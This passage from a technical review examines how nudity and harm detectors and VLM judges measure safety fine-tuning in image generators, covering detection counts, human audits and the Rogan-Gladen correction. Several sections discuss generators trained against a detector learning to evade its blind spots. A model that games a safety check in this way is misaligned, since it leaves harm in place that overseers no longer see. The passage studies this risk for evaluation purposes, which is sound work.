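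The paper doesn't sort the missed images by style, size or explicitness, so it can't show which kinds became more common. It does show that the gap can appear even when no detector is used in training. ESD's training objective, for example, uses the prompt "nudity" and no detector. The images most closely tied to that word are probably the most obvious nudes, which NudeNet also detects best, so an erasure method could remove the easily detected images first without using NudeNet.

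If using NudeNet in training drove harm into its blind spots, guidance should have reduced NudeNet's nudity counts by a larger percentage than the human counts. The opposite happened for three of the four methods. Guidance reduced ESD's count by 56% according to NudeNet and 89% according to people, ACE's by 92% and 95%, and EAP's by 30% and 50%. RECELER's count fell by 59% according to NudeNet but only 34% according to people, which is consistent with drift into blind spots, though one method out of four is weak evidence for it.

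The highest ratios are also the least reliable, because when only 1% to 3% of images are nude, a few false alarms or a different choice of prompts can change the ratio a lot. OpenNSFW2 flagged 5.0% of the images from guided ESD, almost twice the human rate, so some of its detections must be false unless the two sets of prompts differed considerably. Still, these results give no general reason to think that selecting training images with NudeNet makes nudity harder for it to detect.

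### How much of the fall is real

Human ratings suggest that most of the measured fall is real. For ESD, the reduction that people saw was about 80% as large as the one NudeNet measured. For UCE, the worst case among the nine methods, it was 60% as large. With guidance, people saw nudity fall by 76% to 99%.

After ESD, nudity remains at 8% of its original level as measured by NudeNet, but at 27% as judged by people. Using the human figure takes only a fifth off the reported improvement, but it more than triples the estimate of how much nudity remains. NudeNet is therefore largely reliable for deciding whether ESD is better than nothing, but not for estimating how often users will still see nudity.

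Very large reductions are also hard to explain through drift alone. NudeNet's detections fell to 5.4% of their original number in the results of Vysotskyi and colleagues. Suppose its recall was 56.9% before training, as on the Stable Diffusion nudes in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, and dropped to 8.0%, the rate at which its old version flagged WikiArt nudes. The remaining nudity would then be

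5.4% × 56.9 / 8.0 ≈ 38%

of its original level, so it would still have fallen by about 62%. This is only a rough calculation, because the published totals count body parts rather than images and the two recall figures come from different versions. It isn't a strict limit either, since NudeNet's recall is close to zero when none of its listed parts are in view. But almost all the remaining nudes would have to be extremely hard to detect for the true improvement to be small.

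It is still a prediction that rewarding a generator with a detector's score makes it drift further than ordinary erasure does. The incentive is clear, and Vysotskyi and colleagues name the risk, but neither they nor Han and Lee report human ratings that could reveal it. The prediction would be easy to test with images from several checkpoints of one training run. If NudeNet's rate kept falling while the rate from human raters levelled off, the generator would be learning to avoid detection rather than to stop producing nudity. Vysotskyi and colleagues already show images from early, middle and late checkpoints for the objects they erased, and people could rate a similar series for nudity.

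## Reading a published before-and-after result

Most readers of a safety paper have its numbers but not the images or human ratings that could show what the detector missed. They can still learn a lot by checking how the researchers produced those numbers. *SafeDiffusion-R1* is a good example because its headline result looks simple. NudeNet's detections on I2P fall from 646 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 to 15 after safety fine-tuning.

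| Check | Why it matters | The 646-to-15 result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector version | Versions have different networks and training data | Unknown |
| Threshold | A higher threshold gives fewer detections | 0.6 |
| Class list | Bellies, feet and armpits can make up half the total | Eight exposed parts, including these three |
| Unit counted | One image can contain several body parts | Body parts |
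| Prompts | They determine how much nudity there is to find | I2P; seeds and images per prompt unknown |
| Image quality on the sensitive prompts | A broken generator also gets few detections | Match between image and prompt almost unchanged |

### From 646 to 15

The paper tests two versions of its generator. Its abstract reports the best result on each measure, 15 nudity detections and a Q16 flag rate of 18.07%, but these come from different versions. The version with 15 detections, called "Unsafe Anchor", trains without descriptions of safe images as targets.

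| Generator | NudeNet detections | Without bellies, feet and armpits | Q16 flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| Main version | 31 | 4 | 18.07% |
| Unsafe Anchor | 15 | 3 | 33.43% |

Unsafe Anchor's headline count is half the main version's, but almost all of the difference comes from bellies, feet and armpits. Without them, the counts are 3 and 4. The main version also has a much lower Q16 rate, so it is probably the better generator, even though the headline uses Unsafe Anchor's count.

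Detections drop by 97.7% when all eight body parts are counted and by 99% when bellies, feet and armpits are left out. If the researchers scored both generators in the same way, no choice of threshold or class list is likely to explain a drop that large. The result is good evidence that, on these prompts, the fine-tuned generator shows far fewer of the exposed parts that NudeNet can detect.

The training reward came from HPSv2, not NudeNet, so training didn't directly reward the generator for exploiting NudeNet's mistakes. However, the researchers chose the steering strength by its "validation nudity rate". They don't say how they measured that rate, but NudeNet is the most likely tool. If they used it, NudeNet wasn't strictly a held-out detector.

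I2P is a fairer test than the paper's other set of nudity prompts. The researchers used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to write both that set and about 1,900 of the training prompts, so the generator may do well on that set partly because its prompts are so similar to the training prompts.

There is also some evidence that the images remain coherent. The average CLIP similarity between image and prompt is 0.313 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.311 for the main version, measured, judging by the caption, on I2P's nudity prompts. An erasure method called EraseDiff scores 0.179 in the same table. High similarity is an imperfect check, though, because a picture that still showed the requested nudity would also match its prompt well. The paper includes reassuring sample images of clothed people but reports no human ratings.

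### Why a count of body parts is not a share of images

A single image can add several detections to NudeNet's total. *Selective Amnesia* reports that NudeNet found 3,845 exposed parts in 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from a prompt for a naked person, or about 3.8 per image.

At that rate, 646 detections would come from about 168 images, or 3.6% of the total if the researchers made one image for each of I2P's 4,703 prompts. The share would be 13.7% if every detection came from a different image, and it could be below 3.6% if a few crowd scenes accounted for many of the detections. The paper doesn't report how many images had at least one detection, so readers can't tell which figure is closest.

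The percentage fall in detections can differ from the percentage fall in images with nudity. Suppose a generator makes 100 images with four exposed body parts each, and after fine-tuning it makes 50 with one each. Detections fall from 400 to 50, or by 87.5%, but the number of images with nudity falls by only half. Fine-tuning that leaves people partly covered could easily have this effect. The remaining images would be milder, which is an improvement, but there would be more of them than the fall in detections suggests.

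A count of flagged images would solve this problem but would still include false alarms and leave out misses. *Selective Amnesia* reports a manual check of the 16 images from its own generator in which NudeNet had detected exposed female genitalia, and only 10 showed any. It also reports that NudeNet often labelled men's breasts as women's. A few such errors could easily change a total of 15 by a third, though they would hardly affect a total of 646.

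### Why the same model scores 809 in one paper and 646 in another

*Selective Amnesia* also reports NudeNet's detections for Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P. They total 809, and 424 of them are armpits, bellies and feet. The table compares this 2023 count with the 2026 count in *SafeDiffusion-R1*.

| Exposed part | 2023 | 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 295 | 183 | −112 |
| Armpits | 214 | 129 | −85 |
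| Bellies | 171 | 171 | 0 |
| Buttocks | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Feet | 39 | 42 | +3 |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 21 | −2 |
| Male breasts | 21 | 46 | +25 |
| Male genitalia | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Total | 809 | 646 | −163 |

The threshold doesn't explain the gap, because it is 0.6 in both papers. The class list doesn't explain it either, because the 2023 paper includes a ninth exposed body part, the anus, but reports no detections of it.

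The seeds, which set the random noise that each image starts from, could explain some of the gap. *Selective Amnesia* uses one image per prompt and the seeds supplied with I2P, while *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives neither detail. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 163 detections. If each image with any detections has about three, two runs of this size would typically differ by around 65. Different seeds also wouldn't normally cut armpit detections by 40% while leaving belly detections unchanged.

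A different counting rule would fit only part of the pattern. *Selective Amnesia* counts every instance of a body part. If the later paper counted each label only once per image, the counts for breasts and armpits, which come in pairs, would fall most, while the count for bellies would barely change. But the count for male breasts more than doubled. The later paper also describes its figures as numbers of body parts, which suggests that it counted every instance too.

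The most likely cause is a different version of NudeNet. It could detect fewer armpits and label men's and women's breasts differently, which would move some detections from one row to the other. The 2023 paper probably used version 2, since notAI-tech began releasing the 3.0 series that September. The later paper may have used version 3, but in another test it reports an average "unsafe" score, the kind of output version 2's whole-image classifier gives. Neither paper names its version, so the cause remains uncertain.

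The choice of baseline hardly affects the headline result. A fall to 15 detections is a 97.7% reduction from 646 and a 98.1% reduction from 809. The baseline matters more for weaker methods. The later paper reports 212 detections for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting, which is a 67% reduction from 646 but a 74% reduction from 809.

### Comparing results across papers and within one table

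These two papers have unusually similar settings. In other papers, thresholds range from 0.45 to 0.8, the NudeNet version is 2 or 3, and class lists range from genitalia alone to all nine exposed body parts. Published I2P totals for the same generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, therefore range from 209 to 809.

The breakdown in *Selective Amnesia* lets readers isolate the effect of the class list. The next table totals the same detections under three class lists. The six-part list leaves out armpits, bellies and feet, and the four-part list also leaves out male breasts and the anus. Percentages show the drop in detections from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

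| Generator | Nine parts | Six parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 809 | 385 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 555 (−31%) | 210 (−45%) | 198 (−46%) |
| The paper's own method | 292 (−64%) | 118 (−69%) | 118 (−68%) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 204 (−75%) | 71 (−82%) | 50 (−86%) |
| ESD | 133 (−84%) | 47 (−88%) | 43 (−88%) |

Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers filtered nudity out of its training data, scores much better when the class list excludes armpits, bellies and feet. But the generators rank in the same order under all three lists. A comparison can therefore be fair even with an arbitrary class list or threshold, provided the researchers apply it to every generator in the table. It can still mislead if one method leaves more of the images that NudeNet tends to miss.

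Combining rows from different papers is riskier. *Selective Amnesia* reports 292 detections for its own method and 204 for Safe Latent Diffusion. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports the opposite order for the same two methods, with 163 and 212. A reader who took one method's total from each paper could make either method look better.

A single table can have the same problem if its rows come from different experiments. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, two erasure methods have more detections (838 and 906) than the unmodified generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4 (646). Both methods may have backfired, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers ran every method themselves, so some totals may come from earlier papers with other settings. Another row starts from Stable Diffusion v2.1, so the v1.4 total isn't the right baseline for it.

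### Scoring the same images in three ways

Kil and colleagues avoid many of these problems by scoring the same images more than once. They use NudeNet for nudity, Q16 for six other kinds of harm, and a VLM judge for all seven. The judge labels each image safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant. Their "safety rate" is the share of images the judge labels safe or a partial violation.

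The table shows some results on P4DN, a set of 151 adversarial prompts designed to elicit nudity. RECE edits a generator's weights, and SAFREE filters the prompt's embedding. SGF adds guidance on top of SAFREE, and EBSG is the researchers' own method.

| Method | NudeNet flag rate | Full nudity (judge) | Not relevant (judge) | Safety rate (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 88.7% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 25.2% |
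| ESD | 69.5% | 31.1% | 4.0% | 64.9% |
| SAFREE | 29.1% | 21.2% | 7.9% | 70.9% |
| RECE | 13.9% | 1.3% | 28.5% | 70.2% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 6.0% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 70.2% |
| EBSG | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% |

SAFREE with SGF ranks first by NudeNet on all four sets of nudity prompts in the study, including this one, but EBSG ranks first on all four by the judge's safety rate.

Adding SGF to SAFREE cuts NudeNet's flag rate on P4DN from 29.1% to 6.0%, while the judge's rate of full nudity rises from 21.2% to 25.8%. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, NudeNet's rate falls from 32.4% to 12.5%, but the judge's falls only from 20.2% to 18.6%. A drop in NudeNet's recall would produce this pattern. The study's high NudeNet threshold of 0.8 may contribute.

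NudeNet can also give the higher count. It flags more than twice as many of ESD's images as the judge labels fully nude. Some of these may be false alarms, but many may show people in underwear or swimwear, for which the judge has a separate "partial" label. Kil and colleagues don't give NudeNet's version or say which body parts they count, so the cause is hard to establish.

Q16's results also differ from the judge's. On 60 I2P prompts from each of the six categories, Q16 flags an average of 27.5% of SAFREE's images, 30.0% with SGF added, and 30.8% of EBSG's, which are almost equal. The judge's average safety rates are 49.7%, 43.1% and 69.4%, respectively.

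The most striking reversal is on self-harm, where Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting has both the lowest Q16 flag rate of any method (13.3%) and the lowest safety rate (5.0%). This doesn't necessarily mean that its images show self-harm. The judge is instructed to label an image "not relevant" if it contains no people and no sign of self-harm. Such images don't count towards the safety rate, so a generator that produced a landscape without people for every self-harm prompt would score zero.

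These choices matter because Kil and colleagues designed both EBSG and the scoring system that ranks it first. EBSG steers nude figures towards descriptions such as "clothed person", so it tends to keep a person in the picture, which raises its safety rate. If the only question is whether a generator still produces full nudity, the ranking changes, and RECE equals or beats EBSG on three of the four sets of nudity prompts.

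Tuning also helps EBSG. Its average safety rate over seven I2P categories is 73.6% with settings chosen separately for each category, but 66.0% with one shared configuration. The strongest rival, TRCE, scores 64.8%, so EBSG's lead with shared settings is only 1.2 percentage points. In repeated runs on the nudity prompts, safety rates often varied by more than that. Kil and colleagues also publish the NudeNet and Q16 results, which are less favorable to EBSG, and warn that a change in ranking doesn't show which evaluator is right.

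### Collapse is not the same as a miss

Kil and colleagues warn that NudeNet and Q16 label collapsed images as safe, but they give examples rather than a count. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports measurements from an experiment in which the reward only penalised similarity to unsafe prompts. The generator learned to make structureless images that matched no prompt. Its average NudeNet "unsafe" score was 0.018, compared with 0.99 for the original. That was the second-best score of the seven generators compared, even though its images were useless.

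Nobody would see nudity in the collapsed generator's images, so the fall in recognisable harm was real, though collapse also makes a generator less useful. If the detector had instead missed nudity that was still visible, the generator would have looked safer than it was.

RECE and SAFREE with SGF show why the two need separate numbers. Both have a safety rate of 70.2% on P4DN, and NudeNet flags few images from either. But the judge labels almost none of RECE's images as fully nude and 28.5% as not relevant, which for nudity prompts means they contain no person. For SAFREE with SGF, the judge labels about 39 of the 151 images as fully nude, while NudeNet flags only about 9. At least 30 images are therefore possible misses, but the judge also makes mistakes, so people would have to look at the images to confirm them.

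The "not relevant" label doesn't prove collapse either. In another test, Kil and colleagues added noise while EBSG was generating images, then inspected every output that the judge labeled not relevant. All of them were coherent pictures that had drifted from the prompt. RECE's images without people could likewise be good landscapes, though a landscape would still be a poor response to a request for a portrait.

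Researchers often overlook collapse because they test image quality on ordinary prompts and safety on sensitive ones. Kil and colleagues measure quality with FID, which compares two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. On ordinary prompts, with Stable Diffusion v1.4's images as the reference, RECE scores 10.33 and UCE 11.45, so RECE appears to change the generator slightly less. But on Ring-A-Bell, a set of 79 adversarial nudity prompts, the judge finds no person in 45.6% of RECE's images and 3.8% of UCE's, a difference the FID scores don't reflect.

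A paper can help readers judge whether collapse explains a low flag rate by reporting, for the same prompts, how many images are coherent and still show the harmless part of the request. If few do, the low rate is little evidence that the generator can respond safely to those prompts. If most do, collapse is an unlikely explanation, but the detector could still be missing nudity in those images.

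## Using vision-language models as judges instead

NudeNet and Q16 detect only the kinds of harm their training covered. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and responds in text, so a researcher can give it new criteria without retraining it. In several tests, VLM judges caught harmful images that older detectors missed. However, VLM judges can also raise many false alarms, and their results can change a lot with the wording of the instructions.

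### How a VLM judge works

Kil and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model. Their judge labels an image in four steps:

1. The researchers write criteria for one kind of harm, with a definition and examples for each label and rules for doubtful cases.
2. The model receives these criteria and one image.
3. It replies in a fixed format that contains only the name of a label.
4. A program reads the label and adds it to the count.

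The model picks the most likely next token at each step of its reply, so the same image and criteria should always give the same label.

A VLM's answers are much easier to count when they follow a fixed format. Qu and colleagues let their VLMs answer freely, then had to train a separate text classifier to sort the replies into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain".

In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about each image and count the image as harmful if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. On Stable Diffusion images labelled by three experts, this judge caught 94.75% of those showing horror, while plain CLIP caught 48% and a MultiHeaded-type classifier caught 16%. The judge's F1 of 0.8375 implies a precision of about 75%, so roughly a quarter of the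 images it flagged were false alarms.

VLMs might also cope better with stylised or partly hidden content. They are trained on a very wide range of pictures and text, which should include paintings and cartoons. Like whole-image classifiers, they can use clues from the entire scene. The criteria can also include an instruction to ignore style.

### GPT-4V in *UnsafeBench*

*UnsafeBench* tested three VLMs from 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V had the highest overall F1, at 0.709. The open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored 0.549 and 0.559, slightly below the 0.570 that a detector would get by flagging every image.

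GPT-4V's F1 on generated sexual images was 0.827, which means its recall was at least 70.5%. NudeNet's recall on these images was at most 69.8%, so GPT-4V must have caught more of them, though these limits don't show how many more.

GPT-4V did much worse on hateful images. It missed 14.4% of them, about half of Q16's miss rate, but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images in that category. This produced about 353 false alarms and 137 correct flags, a precision of 28%. Its F1 was therefore 0.423, compared with 0.533 for Q16.

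Qu and colleagues report that Q16 and GPT-4V both missed 58 hateful images, but GPT-4V's miss rate implies that it missed only about 23. The 58 are probably the images that at least one of them missed. If so, both missed about 14, and GPT-4V caught around 35 of the 49 hateful images that Q16 missed. GPT-4V would then be a useful second check, as long as someone filtered out its false alarms.

The researchers gave every image to the VLMs with three different prompts. The first asked whether the image was safe or unsafe, and GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61. The second added definitions of the unsafe categories, which raised the F1 to 0.68. The third also told the model to set aside its own definition of unsafe images, which raised it to 0.71. The published score of 0.709 comes from a majority vote over all three prompts, which did no better than the best prompt alone.

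### PerspectiveVision

PerspectiveVision is a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on 80% of the *UnsafeBench* images, about half of them AI-generated. Each training example had an image, a list of unsafe categories and the correct answer. The researchers also included unsafe images whose category was missing from the list, with "safe" as the correct answer, so that the model would learn to apply the list in the prompt instead of a fixed idea of harm.

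The table compares its F1 scores with those of GPT-4V and a simpler classifier. Like Q16, the simpler classifier uses learned prompts on top of CLIP, but the researchers trained it on the *UnsafeBench* images.

| Test images | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V | CLIP with learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UnsafeBench*, held back from training | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.687 |
| SMID | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
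| MultiHeaded's generated images | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| NudeNet's data | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.971 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.931 |

The last five rows are outside datasets. The paper gives averages over them of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the plain means of the scores are 0.815 and 0.789. The simpler classifier's plain mean is 0.802, which matches the paper. PerspectiveVision is still ahead, but only slightly, and the simpler classifier beats it on three of the five datasets.

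PerspectiveVision does best on MultiHeaded's 800 generated images, and Qu and colleagues attribute this to the generated images in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler classifier trained on the same images scored only 0.500. A third design, which adds a trained layer to CLIP instead of learned prompts, scored 0.654, so most of the gain may not require a VLM.

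Fine-tuning made the model's answers steadier. Adding faint random noise to images that the original LLaVA had classified correctly changed its answer on 4% to 5.5% of them. For PerspectiveVision, the fine-tuned version, the figure was 1.4% on *UnsafeBench* images and 3.4% on MultiHeaded images.

### A rubric with four labels

The rubric that Kil and colleagues wrote for Qwen3-VL-8B has four labels, with separate definitions for each of eight kinds of harm.

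"Safe" means that the image contains the relevant subject in a harmless form, such as a clothed person in a nudity test. "Partial" covers mild or ambiguous cases, so it can show whether a method has made images milder without making them fully safe. "Full" means a clear violation, and "Not relevant" means that the subject is missing.

Images rated "partial" count towards the safety rate, so the rate depends heavily on where the line between "partial" and "full" is drawn. For nudity, "partial" includes people in swimwear or underwear, but also people who are topless and clothed below the waist. Many researchers who count NudeNet's detections would call the topless images failures.

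To validate the judge, Kil and colleagues asked 20 people to label 400 generated images. They kept the 328 images with at least three votes and compared the most common human label with the judge's. The two matched exactly on 62.2% of images, and on 82.6% when "safe" and "partial" counted as the same label. With those two labels merged, agreement ranged from 93.0% for sexual content to 70.0% for harassment.

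The paper's precision and recall figures are enough to work out where the judge and the people disagreed.

| Human label | Judge: safe or partial | Judge: full | Judge: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or partial | 160 | 51 | 0 | 211 |
| Full | 2 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| Not relevant | 2 | 2 | 79 | 83 |
| Total | 164 | 85 | 79 | 328 |

The judge caught 32 of the 34 full violations, a recall of 94.1%, but with so few violations the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 98%. The judge's precision was only 37.6%, because it also applied the "full" label to 53 images that people had labelled differently. It labelled 26% of the images as full violations, compared with 10% in the human labels.

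This judge mostly overcounts unsafe images, whereas NudeNet tends to undercount nudity after concept erasure. Only 3 of the 57 disagreements came from the 43 sexual images, while harassment, shocking content and hate together accounted for 31. The judge is therefore much more trustworthy for nudity than you would expect from its overall precision.

Some of the 53 extra "full" labels may reflect different instructions, since the annotators read only a one-paragraph summary of each rubric. Under the complete violence rubric, for example, an armed person in an aggressive pose is a full violation even if nobody is hurt. An annotator who had read only the summary might reasonably have chosen "partial".

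### Why MJ-Bench gives two very different scores

Kil and colleagues also tested the judge on MJ-Bench, a benchmark for models that evaluate generated images. For each of 672 image pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored the safety of each image from 1 to 10 and picked the safer one or declared a tie. Its accuracy was 41.8% with ties counted as errors and 94.7% with ties excluded.

The figures differ so much because the judge declared so many ties. If it chose correctly in 41.8% of all pairs, and in 94.7% of those where it made a choice, it made a choice in

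41.8 / 94.7 ≈ 44%

of pairs. It therefore chose correctly in about 281 pairs, chose wrongly in about 16 and declared a tie in the other 375.

A coin toss would score about 50% on both measures because it never produces a tie. The judge scored lower, at 41.8%, because most of its comparisons were ties. When there was no tie, it was nearly always right, so the low score doesn't mean it is worse than chance. GPT-4o shows the same pattern more strongly, scoring 35.3% with ties included and 100% without them.

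Kil and colleagues average the two figures, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o, at 68.3 to 67.7. The average is hard to interpret, and neither score measures how often the judge would miss a harmful image. A tie could mean that the judge rated both images safe and missed the harmful one, or that it rated both harmful and raised a false alarm. The comparison with human labels is small but more useful for estimating a flag rate.

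### Telling the judge what to look for

A general definition such as "illegal trade" doesn't specify what the harm looks like in an image. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a more specific description for each of its 6,432 prompts. Annotators looked at the images each prompt produced and described what made them risky. The judge receives this description, called the reason, and answers yes or no when asked whether a new image from the same prompt matches it.

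The table shows the share of risky images each method caught in some of the benchmark's 14 categories. The VLM is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is even smaller than the judge Kil and colleagues use.

| Category | Q16 | NSFW detector | VLM with definitions | VLM with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Borderline pornography | 3.4% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
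| Weapons and conflict | 79.2% | 2.6% | 77.2% | 96.2% |
| Blood | 88.5% | 2.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Terrifying content | 94.8% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 92.2% |
| Other disturbing content | 78.1% | 0.9% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| Illegal trade | 21.4% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Company logos | 0.2% | 0.3% | 63.6% | 95.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 47.9% | 17.1% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

The headline comparison, 91.8% against 47.9% and 17.1%, makes the older detectors look worse than they are because it includes subjects they weren't built to detect, such as company logos in Q16's case. On the first six categories, a rule that flags an image if either older detector does would catch at least 88.3% on average. The VLM catches 92.4% with reasons and 86.1% with definitions alone. So for sex, violence and disturbing content, a suitable pair of older detectors would do about as well as this VLM on these images. The VLM's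 main advantage is that it also covers subjects they don't.

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they cover only risky images, so they measure recall. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. The figures don't include the false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much here as it does for the four-label rubric.

The reasons also make the test easier, because annotators wrote them after looking at images from the same prompts. A fine-tuned generator might depict a different kind of harm for the same prompt. If the reason mentions a gun and the new image shows a beating, the judge could correctly answer "no", and the image would count as safe.

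More detail doesn't always help either. With reasons instead of definitions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model from the same family, improved from 59.3% to 76.5% on average but fell from 91.4% to 60.4% on explicit pornography. Anyone using this method should therefore check each model and category separately.

### Stylised and partly hidden images

The evidence that VLMs handle stylised images well is encouraging but limited. The most direct results come from AlDahoul and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o was fairly consistent across photographs, cartoons and sketches but Llama 3.2 was not. Broad training therefore doesn't guarantee consistent results across image styles.

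*UnsafeBench* offers only indirect evidence. GPT-4V's overall F1 was almost the same on real images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707). But flagging every image as unsafe would score 0.532 on the real images and 0.607 on the generated ones, so GPT-4V's advantage over that baseline fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The benchmark's oil-painting test could have shown whether style was the cause, but it didn't include any VLMs. Chen and colleagues name abstract or artistic content as one source of disagreement between people and automated judges, but don't measure how much it matters.

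*Reading Scene States* (2026) varies style directly, though it tests how VLMs answer questions rather than how they judge images. The researchers took 75 images of potentially dangerous situations, redrew each as pixel art, a pencil sketch, an oil painting and a film noir still, and asked eight VLMs about them. The share of harmful answers, averaged over the models, stayed between 57.0% and 61.7% across the five styles. This suggests that style has little effect on whether a VLM reacts to danger in a picture, but it is weak evidence about recall, because a model can recognise a danger and still give a harmful answer.

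The written criteria can also create a blind spot. In the rubrics of Kil and colleagues, six of the eight kinds of harm have a rule that a cartoon or painted style doesn't make a violation less severe. Under the nudity rubric, however, stylised images without clear anatomy count as "safe" unless they are explicit, and ambiguous images get the milder label. This may help explain why the judge raises few false alarms on sexual images, but a judge that follows the rubric could also pass some of the drawn nudes that NudeNet tends to miss.

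Vision-language models (VLMs) do not always follow instructions about art. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a VLM built for moderation, describes a test with two policies, one treating nude art as adult content and the other as normal. SafeVision followed both, while GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5-26B did not. A researcher who changes the definition of harm should therefore check that the labels change with it.

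The closest evidence on partly hidden content comes from the borderline category in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which covers suggestive poses and clothing without direct nudity. Given only a definition, the 3B model caught 91.7% of these images, though NudeNet might have found no exposed body parts in many of them. The whole-image NSFW detector caught 91.5%, so the advantage may come from judging the whole image rather than from using a VLM. None of these results separately measures detection of cropped or covered bodies.

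### Cost, refusals and training against the judge

GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images when Qu and colleagues tested it. At that rate, judging ten images for each I2P prompt would cost about $940 and take 39 hours, and using three judging prompts per image would triple both. Small open models avoid the fee and don't change unless the researcher changes them, but they still need far more computing power than NudeNet.

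Commercial models may also refuse to process an image. Qu and colleagues counted every refusal as "unsafe", reasoning that the image must have triggered the model's safeguards. This is sensible for blocking images, but it can inflate a measured harm rate if the model also refuses harmless medical pictures or paintings. They don't report the number of refusals. A paper that uses a commercial judge should report that number and the result without refusals.

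Not all newer moderation tools over-flag. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared several with human labels on generated images and found high precision but low recall. The tools were especially poor at flagging stereotypes and hateful content.

A generator trained against a VLM judge could learn to exploit the judge's misses, just as it could with an older detector. Qwen3-VL-8B's 94.1% recall gives little assurance against this, because it was measured on images from generators that had not been trained against this judge.

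The judge's false alarms could also distort training. If it labels many harmless scenes of conflict as full violations, the generator would learn to avoid those scenes.

A different VLM could serve as a held-out detector, but it may share weaknesses with the older ones. LLaVA, for instance, processes images with CLIP, as Q16 does.

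## Checking a result with human raters and correcting the number

To check a flag rate, people have to label some of the images, including ones the detector passed. Their labels give the detector's recall and specificity on those images, and a formula from epidemiology can use these to convert the flag rate into a corrected harm rate. The formula is easy to misuse, because recall measured on one generator's images may not apply to another's.

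### Running the audit

An audit compares images from the generator before and after safety fine-tuning, made with the same prompts and seeds.

1. Write the definition of harm before anyone looks at the images. It should cover painted nudes, partly covered people and images that nobody can make out.
2. Run the detector on every image and record its version, threshold and class list.
3. For each generator, draw one random sample of flagged images and another of unflagged ones, from as many prompts as possible.
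4. Shuffle all the samples together. Hide the prompt, the detector's verdict and the name of the generator.
5. Have at least three people label each image independently.
6. Sort the harmful images by style (photographic or stylised) and by visibility (clear, or small, cropped or partly hidden).
7. Report recall for each group and each generator, with confidence intervals.

Raters who know the detector's verdict tend to be biased towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product and film recommendations by language models, lists this as a weakness of its own labels, because the labelling form showed the automated judge's verdict. Seeing the prompt could have a similar effect, since a rater who knows it asked for a nude may see one in an ambiguous shape. Hiding the generator's name won't always stop raters from identifying it, because fine-tuning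 can leave a look that they learn to recognise.

Raters need separate samples of flagged and unflagged images because harmful images may be rare among the unflagged ones. The results then need weighting, as in this invented audit of 10,000 images from a fine-tuned generator.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 500 | 9,500 |
| Images people labelled | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful among those | 190 (95%) | 16 (4%) |
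| Estimated harmful in total | 475 | 380 |

The estimated harm rate is 855 in 10,000, or about 8.6%, and recall is 475 / 855, or 56%. Forgetting the weighting and dividing 190 by 206 would give a recall of 92%. Because the count of 16 harmful images is also small, the 95% confidence interval for their share is wide, from about 2.5% to 6.4%, so recall could be from 44% to 67%.

Recall for each group is less certain still. If a group has 30 harmful images and the detector catches half, the interval runs from 33% to 67%. With 100 images, it narrows to 40% to 60%. An audit comparing small painted figures with large photographic ones may therefore need extra images from the rarer groups, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

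### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It rearranges the equation that links the flag rate to recall, specificity and the amount of harm:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flags the detector would raise if every image were harmless. The denominator is the share of harmful images the detector flags minus the share of harmless images it flags. Dividing by it scales the result up to account for the harmful images the detector misses.

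On the Stable Diffusion images in DataIGM, NudeNet's recall was 0.569 and its specificity about 0.998. With less rounding, a flag rate of 5% gives

(0.05 + 0.9976 − 1) / (0.5686 + 0.9976 − 1) = 0.0476 / 0.5662 ≈ 8.4%.

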